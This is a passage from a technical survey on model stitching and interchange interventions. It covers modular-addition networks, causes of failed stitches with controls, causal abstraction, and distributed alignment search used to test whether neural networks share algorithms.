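$$\sum_{a=0}^{6} \cos\frac{2\pi a}{7} \cos\frac{4\pi a}{7} = 0,$$

and the same holds for every combination of sine and cosine. The sender's embeddings therefore explain none of the variance in the receiver's, and the least-squares map is zero. (Frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ are an exception, since they trace the same circle in opposite directions and a reflection connects them.)

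A task-loss stitch need not reproduce the receiver's embeddings, so orthogonality alone does not rule one out. But no such stitch can get every answer right if it applies the same affine map to both numbers. If every answer were right, the receiver's state after multiplication, averaged over the seven pairs with a given sum, would circle the origin twice as the sum went from 0 to 6, because the receiver has frequency 2. But these averages form an affine image of a regular heptagon with its corners in order, and its outline can go around a point only once.

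A stitch that doubles the angle repairs the mismatch:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (x^2 - y^2,\; 2xy).$$

This map is quadratic, so using it means allowing a more powerful family of stitches. It also makes the stitch between the two different algorithms succeed. Applied to the averaging network's state after attention, it gives $\cos^2(w(a-b)/2)$ times the angle of the sum, which the multiplying network reads correctly. An affine stitch fails for both pairs and the quadratic stitch succeeds for both, so neither distinguishes the pair that shares an algorithm from the pair that doesn't.

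Trained networks are likely to use different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that frequencies compete within each neuron and that the winner depends on the neuron's random starting state. Two networks may still share a frequency by chance, since each has several circles. A sender may also contain a frequency that it hardly uses. Zhong and colleagues found that each main circle in their constant-attention network had a companion with twice the frequency. Without the main circles, the companions gave only 16.7% accuracy, but a linear stitch could read them directly and so supply a receiver whose frequency is twice the sender's main frequency.

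These predictions are also hard to test in practice, because the standard networks in this work embed only 59 numbers in 128 dimensions. Unless training removes all the unused components exactly, the 59 vectors will generally be affinely independent, so an affine map can send each one anywhere. A stitch at the embeddings could then pass the test by magnifying tiny remnants of those components, in effect memorising a table of 59 entries. Testing on new pairs would not reveal this, because every number would already have appeared in training. To detect it, a researcher would have to leave some numbers out of the stitch's training altogether.

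### Whether these are two algorithms

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute the contrast between Clock and Pizza, arguing that both implement one abstract algorithm related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us find, for example, a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10, the only number below 91 in both {3, 10, 17, …} and {10, 23, 36, …}. Each set is a coset, whose members all leave the same remainder.

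A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors, so it can't be decomposed this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks instead use "approximate cosets", groups of numbers that lie close together on a circle of a given frequency. A neuron is active when the answer belongs to one such group. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and combining several frequencies isolates the answer. They prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to $\log p$ is enough to separate the right answer clearly. In their experiments, the number of learned frequencies grew logarithmically with $p$ in Clock and Pizza architectures and in networks without attention.

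At this level, two networks with different frequencies also share an algorithm. To compare neurons, McCracken and colleagues renumber the inputs so that every neuron has frequency 1, after which neurons from the different architectures look alike. But renumbering permutes the inputs, and the example with $p = 7$ shows that an affine map of the activations cannot always reproduce the effect of that permutation.

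This unification is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' findings. McCracken and colleagues write that very different Clock or Pizza circuits can compute the features, and they compare this to implementing one search procedure with different data structures. The two groups differ over the level of description, much as in the case of the two versions of Euclid's algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, that the Clock does not occur naturally in trained networks. They model the input to a neuron in the first layer after attention as

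$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R).$$

If the two phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are equal in every neuron, the neurons' inputs depend only on $E_a + E_b$, and the activations form the Pizza's disc. If the phases are independent, the activations form a torus, a ring-shaped surface, which records $a$ and $b$ separately. The network has not yet multiplied anything in either case. In networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, the activations of neurons with a shared frequency formed a disc for both the Clock and the Pizza, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two architectures had nearly the same distribution of phases.

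This is good evidence that the supposed Clock has not computed the angle of the sum by the time the activations reach these neurons. The ordinary network's gradient symmetricity also supports this, since 33% is well above the zero of an ideal multiplying network. But inferring a shared algorithm from equivalent shapes is close to inferring one from a successful stitch. Two networks could contain the same disc and process it differently, and the distance irrelevance scores of 0.17 and 0.85 still need explaining.

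A stitch after attention could provide evidence in this dispute. For networks that share a frequency, stitching the Pizza network into the Clock network should fail under the original account, but stitching should succeed in both directions if both networks hold the same disc.

### The dispute over group multiplication

A similar dispute concerns groups, which are sets with an operation that combines two elements into a third and can always be undone. Addition modulo $p$ forms a group, and so do the rearrangements of five objects, combined by performing one after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for all finite groups in which the network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices of the two inputs, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. For addition modulo $p$, the matrices are rotations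 and the algorithm is the Clock.

Chughtai and colleagues supported this by analyzing weights and logits and by using ablations, which disable parts of a network to see what changes. They reported that networks consistently learn the algorithm, although the particular matrices they use and the order in which they learn them are arbitrary. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander, Yu and colleagues, reached a different conclusion about groups of rearrangements. According to McCracken and colleagues, it found circuits based on cosets in models trained under identical conditions, which refuted the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal.

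A simple case shows how two such accounts can fit the same network. Suppose rearrangement $b$ moves object 1 to place $j$, and $a$ then moves whatever is in place $j$ to place $i$. The combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place $i$. All the rearrangements that move object 1 to place $i$ form a coset, so a network can narrow down the answer by checking which cosets $a$ and $b$ belong to. Now write each rearrangement as a matrix $P$, with a 1 wherever it moves an object from the column's place to the row's place and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the matrices gives

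$$(P_a P_b)_{i1} = \sum_j (P_a)_{ij} (P_b)_{j1},$$

which carries out the same check for every $j$. In this case, matrix multiplication and matching cosets are two descriptions of one calculation. They are different algorithms only if the description also covers how the neurons perform the check.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, combines elements of both accounts. It describes circuits built from a finite set of vectors that the group's matrices permute among themselves, and finds that the logits are approximately sums of several such circuits. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group, but they have not tested groups between the very simple cyclic groups and the full permutation groups.

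If researchers disagree about whether two networks run the same algorithm, they have no agreed answer against which to check the result of stitching them together.

### Transformers compiled from known programs

One way to know which algorithm a network uses is to write the algorithm first. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. Its examples include programs that sort, count how often tokens occur, and check parentheses. Because the program is known, the network can serve as ground truth for testing methods meant to find out how networks work.

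Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, used Tracr to build the kind of pair that step 4 requires. Two programs detect whether the current token is "b" and the previous one "a". One checks this directly, and the other computes the two conditions separately and then combines them. They agree at all 98 output positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four tokens. Lžičař removed the two directions in which a compiled network stores an intermediate result and recorded how the outputs changed. He then tested whether rescaling a candidate pair of directions could reproduce this change on sequences left out of the fit.

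At four intermediate steps, the correct pair reproduced it with almost no error. The relative error was at least 0.67 for pairs belonging to other named quantities, and between 0.009 and 0.058 for the best of 500 random pairs. At the final output of both programs, however, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one. Letting each candidate mix its two directions freely also removed the correct pair's advantage at three of the four intermediate steps. An affine stitch mixes directions even more freely. The experiment did not involve stitching, but it suggests that mixing directions freely can hide differences between mechanisms.

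Searches of preprints found no study that stitches modular-addition networks or transformers compiled with Tracr, though one may exist elsewhere. The nearest work with compiled networks is Sun and Toneva's comparison of sorting and counting programs. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) compares stitching with a related causal method on small networks trained to count, but these networks learned their algorithms in training rather than having them fixed in advance. Grant also warns that a successful stitch does not necessarily mean that two networks do the task the same way.

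### What a benchmark would need

A benchmark for step 4 would need pairs of networks with the same algorithm and pairs with different ones, at a level of description stated beforehand. Within both groups, the format of the activations and the layer at which each quantity appears should vary independently of the algorithm. Otherwise, a penalty could separate the groups by format or layer rather than by algorithm. The benchmark should include two Clock networks with different frequencies and two that multiply at different layers.

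The networks in a pair should also have matching output probabilities. Clock and Pizza networks differ in their confidence, so a stitch trained to imitate the receiver's probabilities might show a difference that is already visible in the outputs. Lžičař describes a better-matched pair for modular addition, a lookup table and a shared rule that give identical probabilities for every input. The table has a separate entry for each pair of numbers, so changing one entry leaves the other answers unchanged, while changing the rule affects many answers together. For $p = 7$, the table allows 294 independent changes to the predictions and the rule allows 6.

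Researchers should stitch every pair in both directions and at every cut, with untrained senders and self-stitches as controls. For small vocabularies, the test should include numbers or tokens left out of the stitch's training data. Testing many variants of each program, like those Sun and Toneva made, would show how much the penalty varies when the algorithm stays the same. Researchers should report how often the penalty ranks a pair with a shared algorithm above a pair without one.

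The benchmark would also need trained networks, because the activations of compiled networks may be much tidier. Sun and Toneva's experiments suggest a harder test using two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". On a scale from 0 to 1, Sun and Toneva's measure averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Stitching the same models would show whether the penalty is also lower within families than between them. Because the circuits were found by studying trained networks, the benchmark would also need interventions to confirm them.

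## What a failed stitch does and does not rule out

If GPT-2 models failed to stitch into Pythia models, that would show only that one training procedure, searching one family of stitches, found no map that lets the receiver do the task from the chosen layer of the sender. It would not show that the models' different circuits caused the failure. A formula helps separate the possible causes.

Write $\hat{s}$ for the stitch that training produced and $\mathcal{L}(s)$ for the expected loss of the stitched model with stitch $s$. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the permitted stitches and $\mathcal{F}$ all functions of the sender's activations. The penalty that a researcher observes is then

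$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{s}) - \mathcal{L}(B) = \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\hat{s}) - \inf_{\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}}_{\text{search gap}} + \underbrace{\inf_{\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L} - \inf_{\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{L}}_{\text{family gap}} + \underbrace{\inf_{\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}(B)}_{\text{sender gap}}.$$

The search gap is how much worse the trained stitch performs than the best permitted one, including any loss from overfitting. The family gap is the performance lost by allowing only simple stitches. The sender gap is how much worse the best conceivable stitch would perform than the receiver by itself, and it is negative if the sender's layer supports better answers than the receiver gives.

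The search and family gaps cannot be negative, so if the penalty is zero or below, the sender gap must be too. A high penalty does not guarantee a high sender gap, because any of the gaps could cause it. Csiszárik and colleagues accordingly describe the performance of a trained stitch as "just a lower bound" on what is possible.

### Training that misses a good stitch

Mai and colleagues' comparison of DINOv2 and SigLIP2 contains a clear search gap. They placed a two-layer stitch at layer 2, followed by 22 frozen layers. They trained the same stitch in five ways and measured accuracy on satellite images. When training did not use the task loss, they then fitted a linear classifier to the hybrid's final features.

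| Training of the stitch at layer 2 | DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | SigLIP2 into DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss from random weights | 25.1% | 38.7% |
| Matching features at the cut | 49.4% | 29.9% |
| Matching final features | 51.4% | 46.4% |
| Matching at the cut, then task loss | 33.1% | 35.8% |
| Matching final features, then task loss | 51.7% | 53.8% |

Every row uses the same networks and the same family of stitches, so the family and sender gaps are also the same in every row. Ordinary task training therefore missed a stitch from DINOv2 into SigLIP2 that was at least 26.6 points better than the one it found. The best result is within two points of the 53.5% that a linear classifier gets from the intact SigLIP2. With 1,612 test images, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the difference could be noise.

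Matching features at the cut gave a stitch with 49.4% test accuracy, but task training that started from such a stitch lowered test accuracy to 33.1%. Overfitting may have contributed, since the training set had only 14,260 images.

Mai and colleagues blame the long path that the training signal has to travel back through the frozen layers to reach a stitch with random weights. However, matching final features sends the signal back along the same path and works well. The more likely cause, which they also mention, is that the task loss supervises the stitch only weakly, through a single pooled summary of the image, whereas matching final features gives a target for every part of the output.

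Matching activations at the cut can fail, apparently because the frozen layers can amplify small errors. Matching made the distance between the stitched and normal activations very small at the cut, around 0.001, but the distance was much larger at the final layer, especially after early cuts.

Training can also miss a good stitch in small networks. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitches for one pair of networks from 50 random starting points and from 50 least-squares solutions. Most random starts reached similar accuracy, but some got stuck at poor solutions, while the least-squares starts did consistently well. A researcher who trained only one stitch from a random start could have gotten a poor solution and reported the networks as incompatible.

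### Families that exclude the right map

Bansal and colleagues give an example in which a stitch fails although the sender has lost no information. Suppose someone shuffles the positions in a layer's grid, moving each list of channel values to a new place. The original grid is fully recoverable, and CKA between this layer and any other stays the same, but a 1×1 stitch fails because it cannot move values between positions.

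For example, suppose an image consists of two random bits, $x_1$ on the left and $x_2$ on the right, and the task is to report $x_1$. The receiver stores the bits in their original order and reads the left position. The sender stores them in reverse, as $(x_2, x_1)$, and reads the right position. A 1×1 stitch gives the receiver $wx_2 + b$ on the left, which is independent of $x_1$, so the hybrid is right half the time. With a stitch that can swap the positions, the hybrid is always right.

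Allowing such swaps in a real network takes many more parameters. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 values, so an unrestricted affine map from one such layer to another has about 4.3 billion weights, compared with 4,160 parameters for the 1×1 stitch. A larger convolution kernel would not be enough for a random shuffle, because a convolution applies the same local rule everywhere and the shuffle moves each position by a different amount.

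Bansal and colleagues regard this failure as an advantage of the method, since shuffling destroys the spatial structure that a convolutional network relies on. That is reasonable, but it means a failed 1×1 stitch can reflect where the information is stored. They also tried kernels of width 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 between two ResNet-18s with different seeds, and the width hardly mattered. Those stitches already worked with a width of 1, so the test does not show how much a wider kernel would help a failing pair.

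A linear stitch may also fail because the mapping needs to be nonlinear. When Mai and colleagues stitched DINOv2 into SigLIP2 at layer 2, they got 26.1% with a linear stitch and 51.7% with the two-layer one. In the opposite direction, the scores were 50.3% and 53.8%. Nonlinearity seems to matter only in the first direction, although a poorly trained linear stitch could produce the same scores.

A stitch most needs to be nonlinear when the two layers belong to different stages of processing. For example, suppose an affine stitch connects a parity network's three raw input bits to a late layer of the same network that takes the finished parity as input. The stitch gets at most six of the eight inputs right, because it has to replace all the computation in between. Hernandez and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNets, where early blocks stitched poorly into late ones.

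Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, tried to make stitches work between very low and very high layers of image classifiers. He resized the lower layers' output grid by interpolation and used more complex, nonlinear stitches, some with a narrow middle layer to save computation. With these changes, a network that joined the lower layers of a ResNet-50 to the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a small image transformer, came close to the original networks' accuracy on ImageNet.

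This success shows that a simple stitch can fail across a large gap in depth even when the sender has the information. The success is weaker evidence that the networks are alike, because a nonlinear stitch may itself do some of the computation of the layers it replaces. The more it does, the less the result depends on what the sender has computed.

### Senders that lack what the receiver needs

Some failures do reflect what the sender has learned. Untrained senders, for example, fail at deep layers. A less obvious example is the sender that Bansal and colleagues trained on fully random labels. Its early layers also stitched poorly, but the early layers of senders trained with 10% or 50% random labels did not.

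Training on entirely random labels does not reward a network for grouping pictures of cats together, so the network can lower its training loss only by memorising individual images. To memorise them, it must keep them distinguishable, so its layers may still determine the correct class in principle. The failure shows that this receiver could not extract the class through an affine stitch. Part of the penalty in the formula may therefore be a family gap.

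If a layer has lost the information, no stitch can recover it. Bansal and colleagues trained one sender only to distinguish animals from objects. If one of its layers held only that one bit, any stitched model could give only one answer for all animals and one for all objects, so with ten equally common classes it would be right at most 20% of the time. Real layers rarely discard so much, which makes limits of this kind hard to establish.

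A sender may also have the right kind of information but less of it than the receiver normally gets. This may explain why Smith and colleagues' trained stitch from the Stylized ImageNet network into the ordinary one reached only 49.17% at the last cut. They counted this as a failure because the receiver scores 76.13% on ordinary photographs, but the receiver alone scores only 7.15% on the stylised images they used.

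The sender's own accuracy is a more informative comparison. It scores 56.18% on stylised images, and a stitch at the last cut could have matched this exactly. Let $W_A z + b_A$ be the sender's final layer, applied to its features $z$, and $W_B z + b_B$ the receiver's. The affine stitch

$$s(z) = W_B^{\dagger}\,(W_A z + b_A - b_B)$$

makes the receiver output the sender's own scores, provided that $W_B$ has full rank, which is very likely with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features. So at least 7 of the missing points are a search gap. Smith and colleagues trained these stitches for 20 epochs without tuning and ran each experiment once.

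Better training would probably not have raised the score to 76.13%, since the sender's final layer had already learned to use these features for the same task. Smith and colleagues suggest that the stitch likely failed because the sender performed poorly. They add that comparing the networks' accuracies shows a difference in task performance without any stitching.

Mai and colleagues report a similar case with CLIP, another network trained on images paired with text. At layer 22, the CLIP-into-DINOv2 hybrid scored 64.0%, compared with 60.7% for self-stitched CLIP and 69.9% for self-stitched DINOv2. They suggest that a weak sender may discard information that a stronger receiver cannot recover. This explanation cannot hold at every layer, because the same pair beat both self-stitches at layers 6 and 14.

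### Failures that a researcher can certify

Direct matching with a linear stitch is an exception to the problem of imperfect training, because its best solution has a formula. For centred activations $X$ of the sender and $Y$ of the receiver, the least-squares map $X^{\dagger}Y$ explains the following fraction of the variance:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|X X^{\dagger} Y - Y\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2}.$$

If $R^2$ is 0.3, no linear map explains more than 30% of the variance on that sample. The search gap is zero.

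The result also extends beyond the sample. Let $M^*$ be the best linear map for the whole distribution of inputs. On any sample of $n$ inputs,

$$\min_M \tfrac{1}{n}\|XM - Y\|_F^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{n}\|XM^* - Y\|_F^2,$$

and the average value of the right-hand side over many samples is the error of $M^*$ on the whole distribution. The fitted error is therefore too low on average, so a large error on a big sample is good evidence of a large error in general. For convolutional networks, Csiszárik and colleagues treat every grid position as a separate row, which means that the bound covers only maps that cannot move information between positions.

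But a stitch with a low $R^2$ can still perform the task well. The parity explains only 5/11 of the variance in the one-hot count, yet stitching it into the counting network gives perfect accuracy. A high $R^2$ does not guarantee good performance either, because the receiver's later layers can amplify the remaining error.

When a stitch at the last cut fails on the task itself, one can also prove that no affine stitch would reach a lower loss on the training data. Only a linear layer follows the stitch, so the cross-entropy loss is convex in the stitch's weights, and training that converges reaches the minimum. But this only shows what a linear classifier can read from the sender. At earlier cuts, the receiver's nonlinear layers also follow the stitch, so convergence does not guarantee the lowest loss. A proof there needs exact knowledge of the networks, such as the formulas for the idealised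 modular-addition networks.

### Failure and the question of algorithms

The network that stores two bits in reverse order runs the same algorithm as the original, since both hold the same two bits and output the same one, unless the description of the algorithm includes where each bit is stored. The 1×1 stitch between them still fails in both directions. A difference in frequency can also make a stitch fail between two modular-addition networks that both multiply on a circle.

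A stitch can fail even between different depths of the same network. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiment, a stitch from block 1 of a ResNet into block 8 of the same ResNet kept only 40% of the network's accuracy. Both sides of the stitch belong to a network running one algorithm, so the failure must come from the computation that the stitch skipped.

A successful stitch does not rule out different algorithms either, as the lookup table that stitches into any parity network shows. Grant's general explanation is that a stitch only has to produce a small set of activations sufficient for each behaviour and can ignore the rest of the variation in the receiver's normal activations.

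A failure is evidence of different algorithms only if it is less common among pairs that share one. By Bayes' rule, observing a failure multiplies the odds that two networks have different algorithms by

$$\frac{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{different algorithms})}{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{same algorithm})}.$$

If stitches failed for 80% of pairs with different algorithms and 60% of pairs with the same algorithm, a failed stitch would raise the odds that two models use different algorithms by only a third. Nobody has measured these rates for trained networks, but controls can reduce the number of failures unrelated to the algorithm.

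### Controls that make a failure informative

Stitching the receiver to itself at the same layer tests the training procedure. The identity map is a perfect solution, so a failure means that training did not find a stitch known to exist. The stitch should start from random weights, because starting from the identity makes the test trivial.

In their experiment with a penalty on large stitch weights, Smith and colleagues stitched the Colour network into both the Digit network and itself. At one setting, accuracy at the fifth of six cuts was 66.1% for the stitch into the Digit network and only 23.1% for the self-stitch. The penalty was too strong for either score to be informative about the networks, so the 66.1% is not evidence that they are partially incompatible.

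The next control stitches together two networks with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. Unlike a self-stitch, it measures the penalty produced by ordinary differences between training runs. If stitching networks from two seeds already produces a 20-point penalty at some layer, a 20-point penalty between two other networks is unremarkable. The two networks may still have learned different algorithms, so this control provides a baseline penalty but not a case where the algorithm is known to be shared.

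To test whether a stitch failed because it was too simple, a researcher can try a richer one, with a wider kernel to move information between positions or a nonlinear step to replace missing computation. If the richer stitch succeeds, the sender's layer probably had the information in a format the simpler stitch couldn't convert. The researcher must also try the richer stitch with an untrained sender, because the added capacity may be enough to solve the task without useful information from the sender.

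A more flexible stitch can also do worse in practice. Mai and colleagues tried one that adapts a layer of the sender and can mix information between positions. When stitching from SigLIP2 into DINOv2 at layer 22, it scored 65.0%, compared with 71.9% for the linear stitch. To attribute an improvement to flexibility, researchers should use a more flexible family of stitches that contains the simpler one, and start training from the best simple stitch.

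Whether a stitch succeeds can depend on the random seed. When Smith and colleagues stitched noise into VGG19, accuracy depended heavily on the starting weights, and changing the learning rate did not help. In a small convolutional network, they at first found that a trained sender stitched successfully and an untrained one did not. With other seeds, some untrained senders succeeded too, so the original difference was partly due to chance.

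The best of several runs gives the tightest bound on the search gap, but that run should be chosen on validation data, because choosing by test score would exaggerate the result. The spread between runs also matters. Mai and colleagues report 59.8% in one table and 55.8% in another for what appears to be the same stitch, DINOv2 into SigLIP2 at layer 6. They do not explain the discrepancy, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.

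Comparing the two training objectives can show why a stitch failed. If direct matching gives better accuracy than task training, as it did at layer 2 from DINOv2 into SigLIP2, task training missed a good stitch. If only task training succeeds, the sender has the information the receiver needs for the task, but the stitch may not recreate the receiver's normal activations. If both fail, a high $R^2$ suggests that the receiver amplifies small errors, while a low $R^2$ suggests that the sender's layer does not linearly determine the receiver's activations.

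Finally, anyone reporting a failed stitch has to state the baseline and the images used to measure the failure. At layer 22, the CLIP-into-DINOv2 hybrid beats a linear classifier on the intact DINOv2 by 17.3 points but falls 5.9 points short of DINOv2 with a self-stitch. The self-stitch is the fairer baseline here because it could adapt to satellite images just as the hybrid could. For the Stylized ImageNet sender, a fair test would give the receiver a self-stitch trained on stylised images and also report the sender's own score of 56.18%.

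## Interchange interventions as a test of shared algorithms

An interchange intervention directly tests how a network's intermediate quantities depend on each other, which neither a successful nor a failed stitch shows. A researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding part from its run on another input, the source. The researcher then makes the matching replacement in a hypothesised algorithm and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

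One hypothesis about a parity network is that it first computes $v = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and then outputs $v \oplus x_3$. If the base input is 000 and the source input is 101, the algorithm computes $v = 1 \oplus 0 = 1$ on the source. Substituting this value into the run on 000, where $x_3 = 0$, gives the output $1 \oplus 0 = 1$.

The network that keeps a running exclusive-or stores $u$ and $x_3$ at its middle layer. On the source, $u$ is 1. If we copy this value into the run on the base, the layer holds $u = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$, so the network outputs 1, as predicted. The middle layer of the counting network holds only the count, which is 2 for the source. If we copy the count into the run on the base, the network outputs 0.

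This pair of inputs is useful because both have even parity. A network outputs 0 if it ignores the swap or gives the source's answer. To output the predicted 1, it must combine the first two bits of one input with the third bit of the other.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Three-bit inputs give 64 ordered pairs of base and source. Swapping $u$ in the running network gives a match on all 64. After a swap, the counting network always gives the source's parity, which matches the algorithm's answer only on the 32 pairs where both inputs have the same third bit. The count does not determine $v$, so even a swap that could set the new state to any function of the two counts would match on at most 40 pairs.

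### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the formal theory behind this test. It treats the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which each variable depends on the ones before it. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions. The algorithm abstracts the network if

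$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L^{I})\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H^{\omega(I)}\big)$$

for every permitted intervention $I$, where $L^I$ is the network under that intervention and Solve computes the values of all the variables. So intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not show where the network represents each variable of the algorithm. Constructive abstraction, a stricter notion from Beckers and Halpern (2019), requires a location for each one. It divides the network's units into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable and one for leftover units. The state of a variable's group must determine that variable's value.

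Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed the approach for neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. In practice, researchers test a weaker version that uses only values the network produces on actual inputs. They usually measure agreement on a sample of input pairs, because a language model has too many possible inputs to test every pair.

### Why the swap has to be partial

In a feedforward network, the layers after the cut receive only the activations at the cut. Replacing the whole layer's activations with those from the source input therefore removes all information about the base input, and the network gives its usual answer for the source. Any network passes this test if the algorithm also predicts that answer.

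For example, suppose we hypothesize that the running network counts the ones and then checks whether the count is odd, and we match the count to the network's entire middle layer, $u$ and $x_3$ together. Swapping in the source's count makes the algorithm output the source's parity, and swapping in the source's middle layer makes the network do the same. Interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100%, although the network does not count. Constructive abstraction rules out this match because $u$ and $x_3$ do not determine the count, but interchange intervention accuracy does not test whether they do.

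Stitching resembles such a whole-layer swap between two networks. The receiver has no base input, so stitching cannot test how a quantity from one input combines with a quantity from another.

A partial swap between networks can test whether they share an algorithm. The receiver runs on the base input and keeps its own $x_3$, but its $u$ is replaced with a value computed from the sender's activations on the source input. Under the hypothesised algorithm, the output should again be the exclusive-or of the source's first two bits and the base's third.

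| Sender's middle layer | Stitch into the running network | Swap of $u$ into the running network |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $x_3$ | 100% | 100% |
| One-hot count | 100% | At most 75% |
| Parity from a lookup table | 100% | 50% |

The lookup table does no better than chance because the parity of three random bits gives no information about the exclusive-or of the first two. Stitching gives all three senders a perfect score, but the partial swap identifies the one that has the quantity the receiver uses.

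A failed swap is ambiguous, because a sender running the same algorithm one layer ahead of the receiver would hold only the parity at the cut and would also score 50%. Researchers therefore need to try several layers, as with stitching.

### Learning which directions to swap

So far, $u$ has had a unit of its own. Trained networks often spread a quantity over many units. Suppose the running network instead stores

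$$a = \frac{u + x_3}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{u - x_3}{\sqrt{2}},$$

and its next layer recovers $u$ and $x_3$ from these. For the base 000 and the source 101, swapping $a$ alone gives $u = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$, so the output is 0. Swapping $b$ changes nothing, because it is 0 on both inputs. Neither unit gives the predicted 1, although the network still runs the hypothesised algorithm.

Distributed alignment search solves this problem by learning a rotation of the activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere. The new state is

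$$h_{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

The formula rotates both states, replaces the selected coordinates and rotates back. In the example, rotating the pair $(a, b)$ by 45 degrees gives $u$ its own coordinate.

The researcher chooses the algorithm and the number of coordinates in advance. Training adjusts $Q$, with the network frozen, so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The score is the accuracy on swaps left out of training. $Q$ is fitted to produce the right output, like a stitch trained on task loss, but here the right output depends on two inputs in a way the algorithm specifies.

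### Swaps between two networks

Grant extends this method to pairs of networks in *Model Alignment Search*. Each network $i$ gets its own matrix $Q_i$, an orthogonal matrix multiplied by a constant. A swap takes the source state from network $j$ and the base state from network $i$:

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = Q_i^{-1}\big((I - D_i)\,Q_i\,h_i^{\text{base}} + D_j\,Q_j\,h_j^{\text{source}}\big).$$

Two networks allow four kinds of swap, from each network into the other and from each into itself. Training averages the loss over all four, and Grant reports the accuracy of the worst one.

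Swaps within each network push the method toward information that the network itself uses. Suppose the counting network also held copies of $u$ and $x_3$ in units that its late layers did not read. Swaps of $u$ from these units into the running network could then all give the correct answer. But if the matrices are linear, swapping $u$ within the counting network gives the correct answer for at most 48 of the 64 pairs. Its late layers only compare a sum with a threshold, and after a linear swap that sum is a term from the base plus a term from the source. No sum of this form can exceed the threshold in every case where two bits differ and in no case where they match. Testing only swaps into the running network would miss this failure.

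Grant mainly tested small recurrent networks and two-layer transformers on number tasks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a state vector after each. In the main task, the network reads 1 to 20 object tokens, then a trigger, and has to produce the same number of response tokens before stopping. In one variant, the required number is the object count modulo 4, and in another it is the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. In a third, the objects and responses are the same token. All the networks were over 99.99% accurate on their tasks.

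These networks keep reading tokens after a swap, so even replacing the whole state tests how the new state combines with later input. Suppose a network that has seen three objects receives the state of another network that has seen seven. If two more objects follow, the first network should produce nine responses.

Swapping hidden states worked between recurrent networks trained on the main task with different seeds. Swaps between recurrent networks and transformers had low accuracy, although the two looked more alike under CKA and a related similarity measure. Grant expected this failure because earlier work had found that transformers recompute the count from the previous tokens at every step. Changing the state at one position therefore does not give the transformer a new count to carry forward. Step 4 concerns this kind of difference in procedure. However, the experiment compared the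 swaps with similarity statistics, so it does not show whether an ordinary stitch would have missed the difference.

The number variable also transferred less well between recurrent networks trained on different tasks. Distributed alignment search had found a count-like variable within individual networks trained on the main, modulo and rounding tasks, so the lower scores between them suggest that they encode numbers differently. In another comparison, with networks trained on chains of additions and subtractions, the count in the main task matched those networks' variable for the number of operations remaining better than it matched their running total. Restricting the total to the same range, 1 to 10, raised its score, but it remained lower. Two networks can thus share one variable without sharing another, which an ordinary stitching penalty cannot show.

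Grant also tried the method on larger language models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B networks fine-tuned on toxic or nontoxic text. Exchanging states was more accurate between two toxic models than between a toxic and a nontoxic model. But exchanges between two nontoxic models were not significantly more accurate than the mixed exchanges, so the scores did not simply sort the models into two groups.

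### How much less a stitch needs

Grant compared stitching with the new method on the recurrent networks for the main task, varying how many dimensions each could use. Stitches limited to rank 2 were almost perfect, while the new method's swaps needed about four dimensions to transfer the behaviour well.

Grant gives two reasons why stitching needs less than a partial interchange intervention does. A stitch can read directions of the sender's activations that have no effect on the sender's own behaviour. It also replaces the receiver's entire state, so one adequate state for each behaviour is enough. In a partial swap, the new part has to work with the rest of the receiver's existing state.

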